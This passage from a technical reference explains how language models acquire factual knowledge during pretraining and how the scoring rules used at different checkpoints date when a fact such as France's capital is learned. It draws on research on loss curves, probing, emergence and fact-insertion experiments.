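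The evidence also has a gap on how models learn facts, because Michaelov and colleagues used only sentences with no capital letters after the first word. This rules out nearly all names, including "Paris", so the phases they found describe how models learn ordinary words. The Mamba and RWKV models were also small, with at most 169 million parameters, and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

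### Hidden breakthroughs

The average loss can fall smoothly even if the model gets better at predicting individual tokens in jumps, because the jumps come at different times. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that such jumps are common and that splitting the loss by token reveals only some of them. Predicting one token may require several skills. To predict a digit in a sum, for example, a model has to add two digits and sometimes carry a 1 from the column to the right.

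Their method, called POLCA, therefore also splits up the movement of the parameters. Training changes all of them at once, but one can describe the change as a sum of movements in separate directions, just as a walk to the northeast is partly a walk north and partly a walk east. The researchers chose directions in which the slope of the loss changes most sharply. For each token and each direction, they estimated

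change in loss ≈ slope of the token's loss in that direction × distance moved in that direction

and added a correction for curvature. Adding up these changes over the run gives each token a separate curve for each direction. A program then groups tokens whose curves have a similar shape.

The first test used a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, such as hundreds and thousands, but not the cases with carrying. Carries made up at most 51% of any group. Grouping the tokens with POLCA instead raised the highest share to 97%. About a third of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss was already flat.

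The researchers then trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and found groups that mostly shared a grammatical pattern. In one group, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The groups' loss also dropped suddenly in some directions, while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth.

Biderman and colleagues cite this work as a reason to study how models develop during training. The addition experiment supports them well, because the researchers knew in advance which digits required carrying. The Wikipedia results are more tentative, because the researchers chose the final labels by hand and the patterns concern grammar, not facts. A drop in one direction also may not change the model's answer, because movement in other directions can offset it, so a developer who reads completions might not notice such a breakthrough when it happens. Both models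 were tiny, and the method needs frequent checkpoints and heavy calculation, so it is not yet practical for large training runs.

### How well loss predicts benchmark scores

Validation loss is the best single measure of whether a training run is going well, despite what it hides. Nobody has to write questions or judge answers, and Silberstein points out that measuring it takes much less time than training on the same number of tokens. It also reflects everything in the validation text, including subjects nobody would have thought to ask about.

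Chance has little effect on the average next-word error. If the losses of single tokens typically differ from the average by about 3, the sampling error of an average over 10,485,760 tokens is about 3 ÷ √10,485,760, or 0.001. The actual sampling error is somewhat higher because tokens from the same document are related, but it is still small compared with the fall of 0.067 in the example above. Comparing two checkpoints on the same text removes much of the remaining error.

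Loss is also closely related to performance on other tasks. In the OPT models, Xia and colleagues found that perplexity predicted the scores on their 74 multiple-choice tasks well, and that models of different sizes did about equally well at the same perplexity. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, confirmed a similar relationship on more than 6,000 checkpoints. They measured the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions and found that it followed the validation loss along a curve of the form

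benchmark loss ≈ K × (validation loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that a model can reach with the given training data, and K and κ are constants fitted to the checkpoints. Changing the training data shifted the curve considerably. Changing the model's size or the training settings made almost no difference, and even replacing a Transformer with Mamba made little. Two models trained on the same data that reach the same loss will therefore have about the same loss on the benchmark answers.

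A model's loss can follow the curve even if the model doesn't answer correctly. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, one Mamba model never did better than guessing, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the curve as well as it did on other tasks. The correct answers became more probable, but usually not probable enough for the model to choose them. The curve also fits less well at high losses, which mostly come from early checkpoints, when a developer might most want a forecast.

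Predicting the scores themselves is harder. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had trained models of many sizes. The score improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell in only 18 of the tasks (39%). In the other 28, the score got worse, went up and down, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

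The choice of validation text also mattered. On a test of questions asked in conversation, models trained on RedPajama, a collection of web text, scored higher than models trained on C4, another such collection, when both had the same loss on C4 text, but lower when both had the same loss on program code. The details of the test mattered too. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, followed an irregular trend in one study and a clear one in another, which offered a different number of answer options.

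The 39% figure depends on one set of tasks and models, and Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may make prediction more reliable. The figure also describes forecasts from smaller models to larger ones, while a developer who compares checkpoints from one run keeps the data, tokenizer and tests the same.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) accept both findings in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They argue that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if nobody could have predicted those abilities in advance. If this is right, a developer can use loss to compare a run with earlier runs on the same data. Once the model reaches a lower loss than any of those runs did, the developer has to test it to find out what it can do.

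Silberstein ran the CORE benchmark alongside the loss for a similar reason, and called it the only way to be confident that the model was getting smarter. But a benchmark score is also an average. ffcai's model got about half of the Wikidata questions right, and neither that score nor a perfect forecast of it shows which questions the model answered correctly.

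## Turning an answer into a measurement

To find out when a model learned a fact, a developer has to ask about that fact at every checkpoint and score each answer. The scores form an answer trajectory, and its shape depends on the scoring rule as well as on the model. With the same checkpoints and prompt, a model can appear to learn France's capital near the start of training under one rule and near the end under another.

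### Five ways to score an answer

The simplest method is to sample a completion and have a person judge it. This requires no access to the model's probabilities, and a person will accept wordings that a program might reject, such as "a city called Paris". Sampling can also reveal knowledge early. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.05, the word will turn up in about one sample in 20, long before it becomes the model's first choice. But a single sample will usually miss it, and if the word happens to turn up at one checkpoint and not at the next, the model will seem to have forgotten it. Measuring a probability of 0.05 to within about 0.02 takes around 100 samples, too many for a person to read at every checkpoint. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, had a language model judge the answers instead, and confirmed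 by hand that its judgments mostly agreed with people's.

Scoring the greedy answer by exact match, as CORE does for its completion tasks, avoids both sampling randomness and the need for a human judge. But it is strict, so it usually detects a fact some time after the model has begun to learn it. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" has to be more probable than every other token, including "a" and "located", which are also reasonable continuations. Putting a few solved examples before the question helps because they make a short answer more likely.

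A developer with access to the probabilities can skip the completion and record the probability of the answer's first token. This shows progress that no completion would, such as a rise from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. The rule works best for one-token answers. "Charles" could begin "Charles Darwin" or "Charles Dickens", so for longer answers the developer has to multiply the probabilities of all the tokens:

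P("Charles Darwin") = P("Charles") × P("Darwin" after "Charles")

A tokenizer may split "Paris" into several tokens, and the first one might also begin "Parma". Some questions have several correct answers, or one answer with several names, such as "the United States" and "America". Wang and colleagues dealt with this by collecting ten likely completions, grouping those with the same meaning and adding up the probabilities in each group.

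The rank of the right answer is its place when all tokens are sorted by probability. If "Paris" comes second, just behind "a", exact match counts the answer as wrong, but the rank shows that the model was close. The rank can also mislead, because a famous city may rank high after the name of any country. And it can stay at 2 while the probability of the right answer rises from 0.05 to 0.30. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of tests of factual knowledge, describes a variant that ranks only words of the right type. For a question about a capital, this would rank only cities and exclude words like "a" and "located".

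The margin compares the right answer with wrong answers that the developer has named in advance:

margin = ln P(right answer) − ln P(most probable named wrong answer)

A positive margin means that the model gives the right answer a higher probability than any of the wrong answers. This is useful because right and wrong answers can become more probable together, as they did in the OPT models. But the margin depends heavily on which wrong answers the developer chose, and the probabilities of those answers add noise.

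Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this loss of regularity on five families of open models, using intermediate checkpoints for several of them. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer rose quite consistently with training computation, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. They also give an example of why accuracy is even harder to predict. If the right answer to a four-option question has a probability of 0.4, the model is correct when the other 0.6 is spread evenly over the three wrong options, but incorrect when it all goes to one of them.

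### One fact with four dates

The figures below are invented. They show the probabilities of some possible next tokens after "The capital of France is". The last column shows the average probability of "Paris" when the sentence names other countries instead of France.

| Step | "a" | "London" | "Rome" | "Paris" | Rank of "Paris" | "Paris" after other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 38 | 0.004 |
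| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 30,000 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 2 | 0.016 |
| 60,000 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.008 |

Suppose the developer has named Lyon, Marseille and Rome as wrong answers, and Rome is always the most probable of the three. The scoring rules then date the fact as follows:

| Scoring rule | Requirement | First step that meets it |
|---|---|---|
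| Margin | "Paris" ahead of the three wrong answers | 2,000 |
| Rank | "Paris" among the top ten tokens | 10,000 |
| First-token probability | At least 0.10 | 30,000 |
| Exact match | "Paris" as the greedy answer | 60,000 |
| One sampled completion | Begins with "Paris" | Depends on chance |

The margin is positive at step 2,000 only because "Paris" is more common than "Rome" in this model's training text. If the developer had included London, the margin would have stayed negative until step 30,000. Exact match gives the latest date because "a" can be more likely than "Paris" as the first word. At step 30,000, Paris is already by far the most likely city, but the model's greedy completion might be "a city on the Seine". Sampling is the least predictable rule, since even at step 60,000 a sampled completion will probably not begin with "Paris".

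### Comparing France with other countries

Between steps 2,000 and 10,000, the probability of "Paris" rises tenfold, which looks like progress on the capital of France. But it rises just as much after the names of other countries. The model has learned that a well-known city often follows "The capital of", and nothing yet about France in particular. To separate the two, the developer can compare the probabilities directly:

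log-ratio = ln(P("Paris" after the sentence about France) ÷ average P("Paris" after the same sentence about other countries))

A log-ratio of zero means that naming France makes no difference. In the example, the log-ratio is 0 at the first two checkpoints, ln 10 (about 2.3) at step 30,000, and ln 55 (about 4.0) at step 60,000. So the model learned to connect Paris with France between steps 10,000 and 30,000.

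The log-ratio can also rise because the model learns about other countries. When it learns that Germany's capital is Berlin, "Paris" becomes less probable in the sentence about Germany. In the example, the log-ratio rises by 2.3, of which ln(0.16 ÷ 0.04), or 1.4, comes from the sentence about France and the remaining 0.9 from the sentences about other countries. The developer also needs the plain probability, because "Paris" could be ten times as probable after France as after other countries and still be far too improbable to appear in a completion.

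Changing the country doesn't show whether the model has learned the word "capital" or only that France and Paris go together. To find out, the developer has to keep France and change the relation, for instance to "The largest port in France is". Youssef and colleagues describe a method that compares the probability of "Hawaii" after "Obama was born in" with its probability after "Obama worked in". *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* (2023) makes one comparison with a different subject and one with a different relation, then takes the geometric mean of the two ratios. It also counts alternative names for the same thing as one answer.

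### LAMA and the correction for chance

Researchers began to test language models for facts on a large scale in 2019, when *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* introduced a test called LAMA (Language Model Analysis). LAMA turns facts into statements with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___", and scores a model by how highly it ranks the right word within a fixed vocabulary. The part that later studies used most has up to 1,000 facts from Wikidata for each of 41 relations. To keep scoring simple, it includes only facts whose answer is a single token.

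Most of the early results come from BERT, a Google model that, unlike the models in this reference, fills in blanks using the words on both sides. With LAMA's handwritten prompts, BERT's first choice was right for 31.1% of the facts, according to Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*. Researchers at first treated such scores as a lower bound on what a model knew, since a better prompt might bring out more facts.

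As in CORE's completion tasks, random guessing would score close to zero, so the 31.1% seems to need no correction for chance. But some answers are very common. In the data that Zhong and colleagues used to tune prompts, the continent was Antarctica in 72% of cases. Giving the most common answer to every question about a relation would be right 22.0% of the time. A better correction therefore uses this rate instead of random guessing, in the formula that CORE uses for centered accuracy:

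| Type of relation | BERT | Most common answer | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries and capitals | 68.0% | 1.8% | 0.67 |
| Many subjects share an answer, e.g. place of birth | 32.4% | 23.9% | 0.11 |
| Several answers per subject, e.g. neighboring countries | 24.7% | 22.0% | 0.03 |
| All | 31.1% | 22.0% | 0.12 |

The correction barely changes the score for capitals, because each country has a different one, but it removes most of the score for the other types. It is only a rough guide, since the facts BERT gets right may not be the ones that the most common answer gets right. Still, it gives developers a reason to ask about capitals rather than continents or native languages. A model can learn which answers are common well before it learns which subjects they belong to, and during that time a rising score reflects only this no-knowledge baseline.

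### When the prompt supplies the answer

Handwritten prompts may not be the best way to get facts out of a model, so researchers used programs to search for better ones. AutoPrompt chose words one by one to make the right answers on a set of practice facts more probable, and it raised BERT's score on LAMA from 31.1% to 42.2%. OptiPrompt, by Zhong and colleagues, adjusts lists of numbers that take the place of words in the model's input, and it reached 48.6%.

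BERT was the same model in all three cases, so the new prompts must have either brought out facts that BERT already contained or carried information from the practice facts. The practice facts could help with the test even though the two didn't overlap. Zhong and colleagues found that a simple word-counting program, with no language model in it, got 24.6% of LAMA right after seeing the practice facts. For instance, it had learned that organizations with "football" in their name usually belong to FIFA.

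To see whether prompts could pick up such patterns, the researchers replaced all of BERT's parameters with random numbers and tuned prompts for the resulting network. It had not been trained on any text, so it could not have learned any facts. AutoPrompt found no prompts that produced right answers, but OptiPrompt found some that did, mostly by making the network give the most common answer. On the trained BERT, AutoPrompt's prompt for the office a person held, which began "explorers voting municipal", similarly led BERT to answer "bishop" every time.

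The researchers then divided the test into 10,546 easy facts, which at least one of three programs could predict from the practice facts alone, and 23,493 hard ones.

| Prompt | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Most of AutoPrompt's gain came from the easy facts. OptiPrompt also gained 8.7 points on the hard ones, so it probably brought out some knowledge that the handwritten prompts had missed, although Zhong and colleagues caution that the hard facts may have been predictable too. On capitals, the plain handwritten prompt did best.

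Tuning prompts is riskier when a developer is comparing checkpoints. If a program tunes a new prompt for each checkpoint, a later one can score higher because it is easier to steer, and an early one can appear to know facts that came from the tuning. Using the same ordinary sentence as the prompt for every checkpoint avoids these problems, although it may underestimate what each one knows.

### Thresholds and sudden learning

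To give a fact a single date, its emergence step, the developer has to choose a threshold. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.01 for the probability of "Paris" gives step 10,000, a threshold of 0.10 gives step 30,000 and one of 0.25 gives step 60,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, puts the general case in one formula:

A = P(Z > τ)

where Z is a continuous score, τ is the threshold and A is the success rate that a benchmark reports. If Z rises smoothly past the threshold, A can still shoot up. For a single question with exact match, the score can only be 0 or 1, so its trajectory has to jump even if the model learned the fact gradually.

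This is the core of a long dispute about larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it from the small models' progress. For example, when adding three-digit numbers, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80% (recounted in Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, 2025).

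Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps often come from the scoring. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

assuming that the errors are independent. With three digits, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. This is a much steadier improvement, especially as the last step in size was by far the largest.

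Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the idea on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but performance improved smoothly when they counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs instead. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. With more questions, even the small models did better than chance. The researchers also found that more than 92% of a list of claimed emergent abilities from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice. They added that real emergent abilities might still exist.

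Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the right sum is 9,724 and the model writes 2,724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. The objection weakens the claim that the model was gradually learning to add, but not the point that exact match can turn gradual changes in the output into a jump.

Other replies looked for jumps that remain under continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used intermediate checkpoints and found that performance on two large sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, started to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. The same turning point appeared in the probability of the correct answer and in the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*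 (2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues found abrupt changes between Olmo 3 checkpoints on tests that tempt a model to follow a superficial pattern. The changes remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with P(correct) − P(incorrect).

Chance during training may explain some of the disagreement. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Zhao and others, who trained 200 to 250 small models of each size from different random starting points. Near the size at which the task became learnable, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose smoothly with size. A researcher who trains only one model of each size might therefore see a jump or a smooth curve, depending on which group each model falls into.

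The loss on single tokens is also a continuous score, and in the runs by Chang, Tu and Bergen it often changed suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. A developer who sees the answer change from "London" to "Paris" should therefore look at the log-probability of "Paris" over the same interval. If it rose steadily, the sudden change came from the scoring rule, but if it also jumped, the model probably changed quickly.

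### Whether confidence keeps up with knowledge

All of these scores require the developer to know the right answer. When there is no answer key, the probability a model assigns to its own answer might substitute for one. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it assigns its answer a probability of 0.7. Wang and colleagues tested whether this confidence tracks a model's knowledge during training. They used checkpoints of both Olmo 3 models and of Marin, another open model, with 8 billion parameters.

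The models answered 5,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Jeopardy, two sets of trivia questions. Among other things, the researchers measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence is useless and 1 means it is perfect. The models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on all the questions together, so their confidence seems reliable.

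Some questions are easy at every checkpoint and others are always hard. When the researchers applied an earlier checkpoint's confidence to later checkpoints' answers, the TriviaQA score was still about 0.83 to 0.85, even though this confidence couldn't reflect anything learned in between. They therefore looked separately at questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong. On these, Marin's score on Jeopardy fell from 0.886 to 0.760. Trusting later checkpoints more than earlier ones, without looking at the answers, would have scored 0.735.

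Another of their measures gives improvements and setbacks equal weight, so trusting the later checkpoint by default doesn't raise the score. By this measure, the checkpoint with the right answer was the more confident one in only about two thirds of cases, for all three models and both sets of questions. An increase in a model's confidence in an answer between two checkpoints is some evidence that the model has learned the fact, but it will often be misleading.

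Wang and colleagues also trained the models to state how confident they were. When this training used the later checkpoints themselves, the Marin score rose from 0.760 to 0.825, so the model contained information about its own reliability that its answer probabilities didn't reflect. The training carried over well from early checkpoints to late ones, but not from late to early. For the smaller Olmo 3 model on TriviaQA, training on the checkpoint at 10% of the run gave a score of 0.870 on the final checkpoint, while training on the final checkpoint gave only 0.671 on the 10% checkpoint. A developer who wants to compare confidence across a run should therefore not calibrate it on the finished model and apply that calibration to earlier checkpoints.

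## How a model comes to learn a fact

An answer trajectory shows when a model's answer changed, but not what text the model had trained on in the meantime or what changed inside it. This is hard to study with real facts, because researchers can't easily count how often the training text mentions the capital of France, or in how many wordings. Two groups of researchers avoided this problem by inventing facts, which let them control every appearance. One group trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, and the other added invented passages to the training text of an existing 7-billion-parameter model.

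### A population of invented people

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses 64,000 invented people in its standard experiment. Each has a unique full name and six attributes: date of birth, place of birth, university, field of study, employer and current city. One, James Frida Zhu, comes from Shanghai, has a degree in statistics and lives in Cairo. A program chose the attributes at random and independently of each other, so the model can't work out one fact from another.

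To write a biography, the program picks a sentence pattern for each attribute, fills in the name and the answer, and shuffles the six sentences. Each attribute has 25 patterns, but each person's training biographies use only 20. The researchers tested the model on the other five, so a model that had only memorized sentences about Zhu would fail.

The model was a Transformer with 8 layers and 44 million parameters. It trained for 16,000 steps on 128 biographies per step, or about 32 biographies per person. The researchers measured its loss only on the words that give the answer, such as "Shanghai" after "James Frida Zhu is a native of". They added up the loss over all the tokens of an answer, so a company name counts as one prediction however long it is.

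### The no-knowledge baseline

A model can do much better than an untrained one without knowing anything about Zhu. It only has to learn that "is a native of" leads to a city, and how common each city is. The lowest average loss that such a model can reach is the entropy of the answers:

no-knowledge baseline = −(sum of p × ln p over all possible answers)

where p is the share of cases in which an answer is correct. If there are n answers and all are equally common, each p is 1/n and the formula reduces to ln n.

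Suppose a test asks once for the capital of each of 195 countries, and every country has a different capital. A model that knows the list of capitals but not which country each belongs to can do no better than give each one a probability of 1/195, or about 0.5%. Its loss is then

ln 195 ≈ 5.27

If a model's average loss is below 5.27, it must have connected at least some countries with their capitals. Each invented person's details could come from 800 cities, 200 universities, 100 fields of study, 500 employers and about 74,000 dates. Averaging the logarithms of these numbers, with cities counted twice, gives a baseline of about 6.8.

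The baseline depends on how often each answer comes up, so a developer has to compute it from the actual questions. If half of the questions were about France and the other half were spread evenly over the remaining countries, the baseline would drop to 3.33, because always favoring "Paris" would work well. Real names, unlike the invented ones, can also give away part of the answer. A model could guess Tunis for Tunisia or Guatemala City for Guatemala from the spelling, and beat the baseline without having read which city is the capital.

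### The three phases

The loss on the answers went through three phases. In the first, which was very short, the model learned only which answers were possible and how common they were. This lowered the loss to the no-knowledge baseline of 6.8 per answer, a large improvement, since an untrained model with this vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.4 per token.

In the second phase, the loss stayed at the baseline and almost none of the answers were right. In the third, the loss fell below the baseline and accuracy rose gradually, as the model learned which answer belonged to which person.

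Zucchet and colleagues varied the number of people from 4,000 to 256,000, and the length of the plateau grew almost in proportion. The model has to train on several biographies of Zhu before it can learn that they all name Shanghai, and with more people, each one appears less often. The three phases also appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, with models of up to 400 million parameters, and with a recurrent network instead of a Transformer.

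In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) found the same plateau when they trained Pythia-160M, a small open model design, on biographies of 100,000 other invented people. During the plateau, questions with the same sentence pattern got similar answers whichever person they were about, so the model was relying mostly on the pattern rather than the name. Their explanation is that the words of a pattern appear in many people's biographies, while a name appears only in one person's, so the model learns what follows the pattern much sooner.

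### What changes during the plateau

The model keeps changing during the plateau even though its score stays flat. Knowing how a Transformer retrieves a fact helps explain what changes. Each layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, using a set of weights called the attention pattern to determine how much each token takes from each earlier one. The feed-forward part processes the information at each token separately, and earlier research suggests that it stores many of the facts.

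When a model completes "James Frida Zhu is a native of", its first layer combines the three names at the token "Zhu". Feed-forward parts then add what the model has stored about this person. Attention in a late layer brings the place of birth to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

When the model predicts the wrong city for Zhu, the training program adjusts the parameters that contributed to the prediction. If the model used little information from Zhu's name when predicting the city at the end of the sentence, most of the adjustment changes how it processes the other words, and it learns little about Zhu.

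Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing attention patterns. They trained a reference model and saved it at several points. Then they trained a new model from the same initial parameters, but made it use the attention patterns that one of the saved models produced for the same text. The rest of the new model trained as usual. If the saved patterns were useful for retrieving facts, the new model would learn faster.

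Attention patterns from after the plateau removed it altogether. Among patterns saved during the plateau, later ones helped more, so the reference model's attention had been improving while its score stayed flat. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. The reference model had by then just learned to predict a city from words like "native of", and it attended less to names than before.

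The researchers also measured this attention directly. It dropped at first and then rose throughout the plateau, as their explanation predicts. This measurement alone shows only a correlation, but the replacement experiment changed only the attention patterns, so it is good evidence that they affect how fast the model learns. It is weaker evidence for the exact route the information takes.

### Famous and obscure people

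Real text mentions France far more often than Tuvalu. To imitate this, Zucchet and colleagues ranked the people and made the person at rank i appear with a probability proportional to

i^−α

With α = 0, all people appear equally often, and with α = 1, the person at rank 1 appears a hundred times as often as the person at rank 100. In runs of 16,000 steps, the plateau was shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8. The most frequent people appear often enough for the model to learn how to retrieve facts about them, and it can then use the same attention patterns for everyone else.

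The disadvantage of including some people more often is that the model learns about the others more slowly. In one run, 8,000 of 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the others. By the end, the model answered questions about these 8,000 correctly, but only around half of its answers about the others were right.

Training on a small group first and then on everyone combined the two advantages and reached 95% accuracy with 128,000 people. A model trained on only 83,000 people throughout got 98% of their attributes right, which would be 63% of the attributes of all 128,000.

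### False answers arrive with knowledge

The researchers also asked the model about 16,000 people who never appeared in the training text. An ideal model would spread its probability over all the possible answers for these people, as the model did for everyone during the plateau, so its loss would stay at the no-knowledge baseline.

Shortly after the plateau, as the model started to answer correctly about the people it had read about, its loss for people it had not read about rose above the baseline. It had begun to hallucinate, giving confident wrong answers about them. In the example with 195 capitals, suppose a model knows nothing about a country but gives one randomly chosen city a probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Its average loss is about 5.9, which is higher than the 5.27 it would get by giving every city the same probability.

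The model was less confident about unknown people than about known ones, so its confidence was still of some use in judging which answers to trust. Even so, when a developer asks for the capital of a little-known country, an early checkpoint may give a vague answer and a later one may confidently name the wrong city. The later answer may appear just when the model is learning the capitals of better-known countries, even though it looks like a step backwards.

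### Inserting facts into a real training run

The biographies don't show what happens in a model trained on text about many subjects at once. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied this with the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3. They resumed training from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They used the original training text in its original order, except that they replaced a small part of some batches with passages about things that don't exist.

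GPT-4 wrote 120 such passages. One describes the fortieth government of Mars, under a prime minister called Zorgon. Forty of the passages appeared in training ten times each, once every 100 steps. Another 40 appeared on the same schedule but in a new wording each time, and the last 40 appeared only once. Training then continued for 1,500 steps without any of the passages.

The researchers wrote 15 unfinished sentences for each passage, 1,800 in all, and measured the probability of the right ending after every step. There were three kinds:

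| Kind of question | What the model has to complete | Example of an ending |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | A sentence copied from the passage | "Zorgon's leadership" |
| Reworded | The same sentence in different words | "Zorgon's leadership" |
| Combined | A new sentence that draws on several statements in the passage | "Deimos", the moon with which Mars made an agreement |

After each exposure, the probability of the right ending jumped. It peaked some steps later, because the training program carries part of each correction over into the following steps. The gain was largest for the exact sentences, smaller for the reworded ones and smallest for the combined ones. The probability then fell, but usually not all the way back, so the next exposure could add to the remaining gain.

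The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. But a model already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion. Chang, Park and colleagues conclude that a model learns more facts in a longer run because it is exposed to more facts more often, not because it gets better at learning from a single passage.

An invented example shows how such gains can add up to a change of answer. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.001 after "The capital of France is". Each mention of the fact raises the logarithm of this probability by 0.2, and half of the gain fades before the next mention. The net gain is then 0.1 per mention, so it takes

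ln(0.20 ÷ 0.001) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 53

mentions for the probability to reach 0.20. If "London" stands just below 0.20, the greedy answer changes at the 53rd mention, although this one taught the model no more than the others did.

### How fast the gains fade

To measure forgetting, Chang, Park and colleagues calculated how much of the total gain was left after the last exposure:

share retained = (ln p now − ln p before the first exposure) ÷ (ln p at the last peak − ln p before the first exposure)

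This share fell roughly in a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the number of steps since the peak:

loss of retained share ≈ a × log₁₀(t₂ ÷ t₁)

where t₁ and t₂ are two numbers of steps since the peak, and a is the decay constant. For the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, the constants were as follows:

| Kind of question | Same text ten times | New wording each time |
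|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Reworded | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Combined | 0.20 | 0.15 |

With a constant of 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the gain between steps 10 and 100 and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000, so forgetting slows over time.

If the line for exact sentences in repeated passages continued unchanged, the gain would disappear entirely after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. Chang, Park and colleagues suggest that a model cannot learn a fact that comes up less often than some such limit, however long it trains, because it loses each gain before the next exposure. This would help explain why models are bad at rare facts. But the researchers followed the model for only about 1,500 steps after the last insertions, so the 25,000-step figure is a long extrapolation. They also point out that the real limit probably varies with the kind of fact, for instance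 because related facts can support each other.

They didn't ask the model to write out its answers either, so the experiment doesn't show how high the probability has to rise before the model gives the right one. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) give one such figure in *Train Once, Answer All*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and inserted reworded versions of four of the same passages throughout the run. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability of the right answers and inserted more or less text to keep it rising on schedule. By the end, the average probability was 0.05 and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. The inserted text totaled 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million per passage. The measured probability went up and down a lot, and another language model wrote the rewordings, from which a model may learn less than from natural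 text.

### Repeating a text and rewording it

On all three kinds of question, OLMo gained more at first from seeing the same passage repeated than from seeing it reworded. But the gains from repetition faded faster, and 2,000 steps after the start both groups were at a similar level. Rewording mainly changed what the model learned. With repeated passages, the model did clearly better on exact sentences than on reworded ones, but this difference almost disappeared with reworded passages.

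It is less certain that the model forgets reworded passages more slowly than repeated ones. At 1.5 trillion tokens, it forgot them slightly faster on the combined questions. In additional runs with a sixteenth of the batch size, the model forgot both kinds at about the same rate.

Varied text helped much more in other experiments. Wang, Shang and colleagues trained their Pythia model on either one or five different biographies per person. In both cases it learned to predict about 95% of the answers in its training text correctly, judging by the first token. On new wordings, the model trained on five biographies still got 95% right, but the one trained on a single biography got only 15%. If a developer had tested the single-biography model with sentences from its training text, it would have seemed to know nearly everything.

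Training on varied examples also seems to help a model retain facts through later training. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes teaching 20 invented facts, one after another, to Qwen3-4B, an open model that was already trained. After the last fact, the model correctly answered 36.8% of the questions about the first 19 if it had been taught with varied examples, and 2.9% if it had been taught with the same statements repeated. This test is harsher than ordinary training, in which facts recur.

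### The France prompt again

Given these experiments, a model that changes its answer to "The capital of France is" from "the" to "London" has probably made progress. It has learned that a city should come next, which is what the biography model learned in its first phase. The no-knowledge baseline gives a rough size for this step. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, an untrained model has a loss of about 11.1 on "Paris". If it learns to spread its probability evenly over 195 capitals, the loss falls by 5.8, to 5.27. If it later gives "Paris" a probability of 0.41, as in the first invented example, the loss falls by another 4.4, to 0.89. By this measure, more than half of the improvement comes before the model knows anything specific to France.

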